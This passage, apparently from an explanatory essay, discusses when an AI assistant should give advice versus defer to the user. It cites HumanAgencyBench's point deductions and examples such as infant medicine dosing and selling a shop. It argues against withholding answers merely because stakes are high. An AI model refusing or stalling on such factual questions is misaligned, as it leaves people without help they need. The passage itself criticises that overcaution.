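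Alternatively, the assistant could hold back more when more is at stake. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for assistants, deducts eight points for making an important decision for the user or pushing hard for one option. It deducts only two for failing to mention that the decision is up to the user. An assistant can therefore give advice and still score well if it is open about its limits and doesn't push.

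High stakes alone are a poor reason to withhold an answer. Anthropic found people asking about medication doses and infant care, where mistakes are dangerous but the right answer doesn't depend on the user's values. If a parent asks how much medicine to give a baby, the assistant may need to ask a clarifying question about the baby's weight, but not a probing question about the parent's priorities. Selling the shop is also a serious decision, but a probing question is worthwhile there because the decision depends on how the owner wants to spend the next ten years. When someone is in immediate danger, Sharma and colleagues argue that safety should come first, because trying to preserve the person's independence could delay the help they need.
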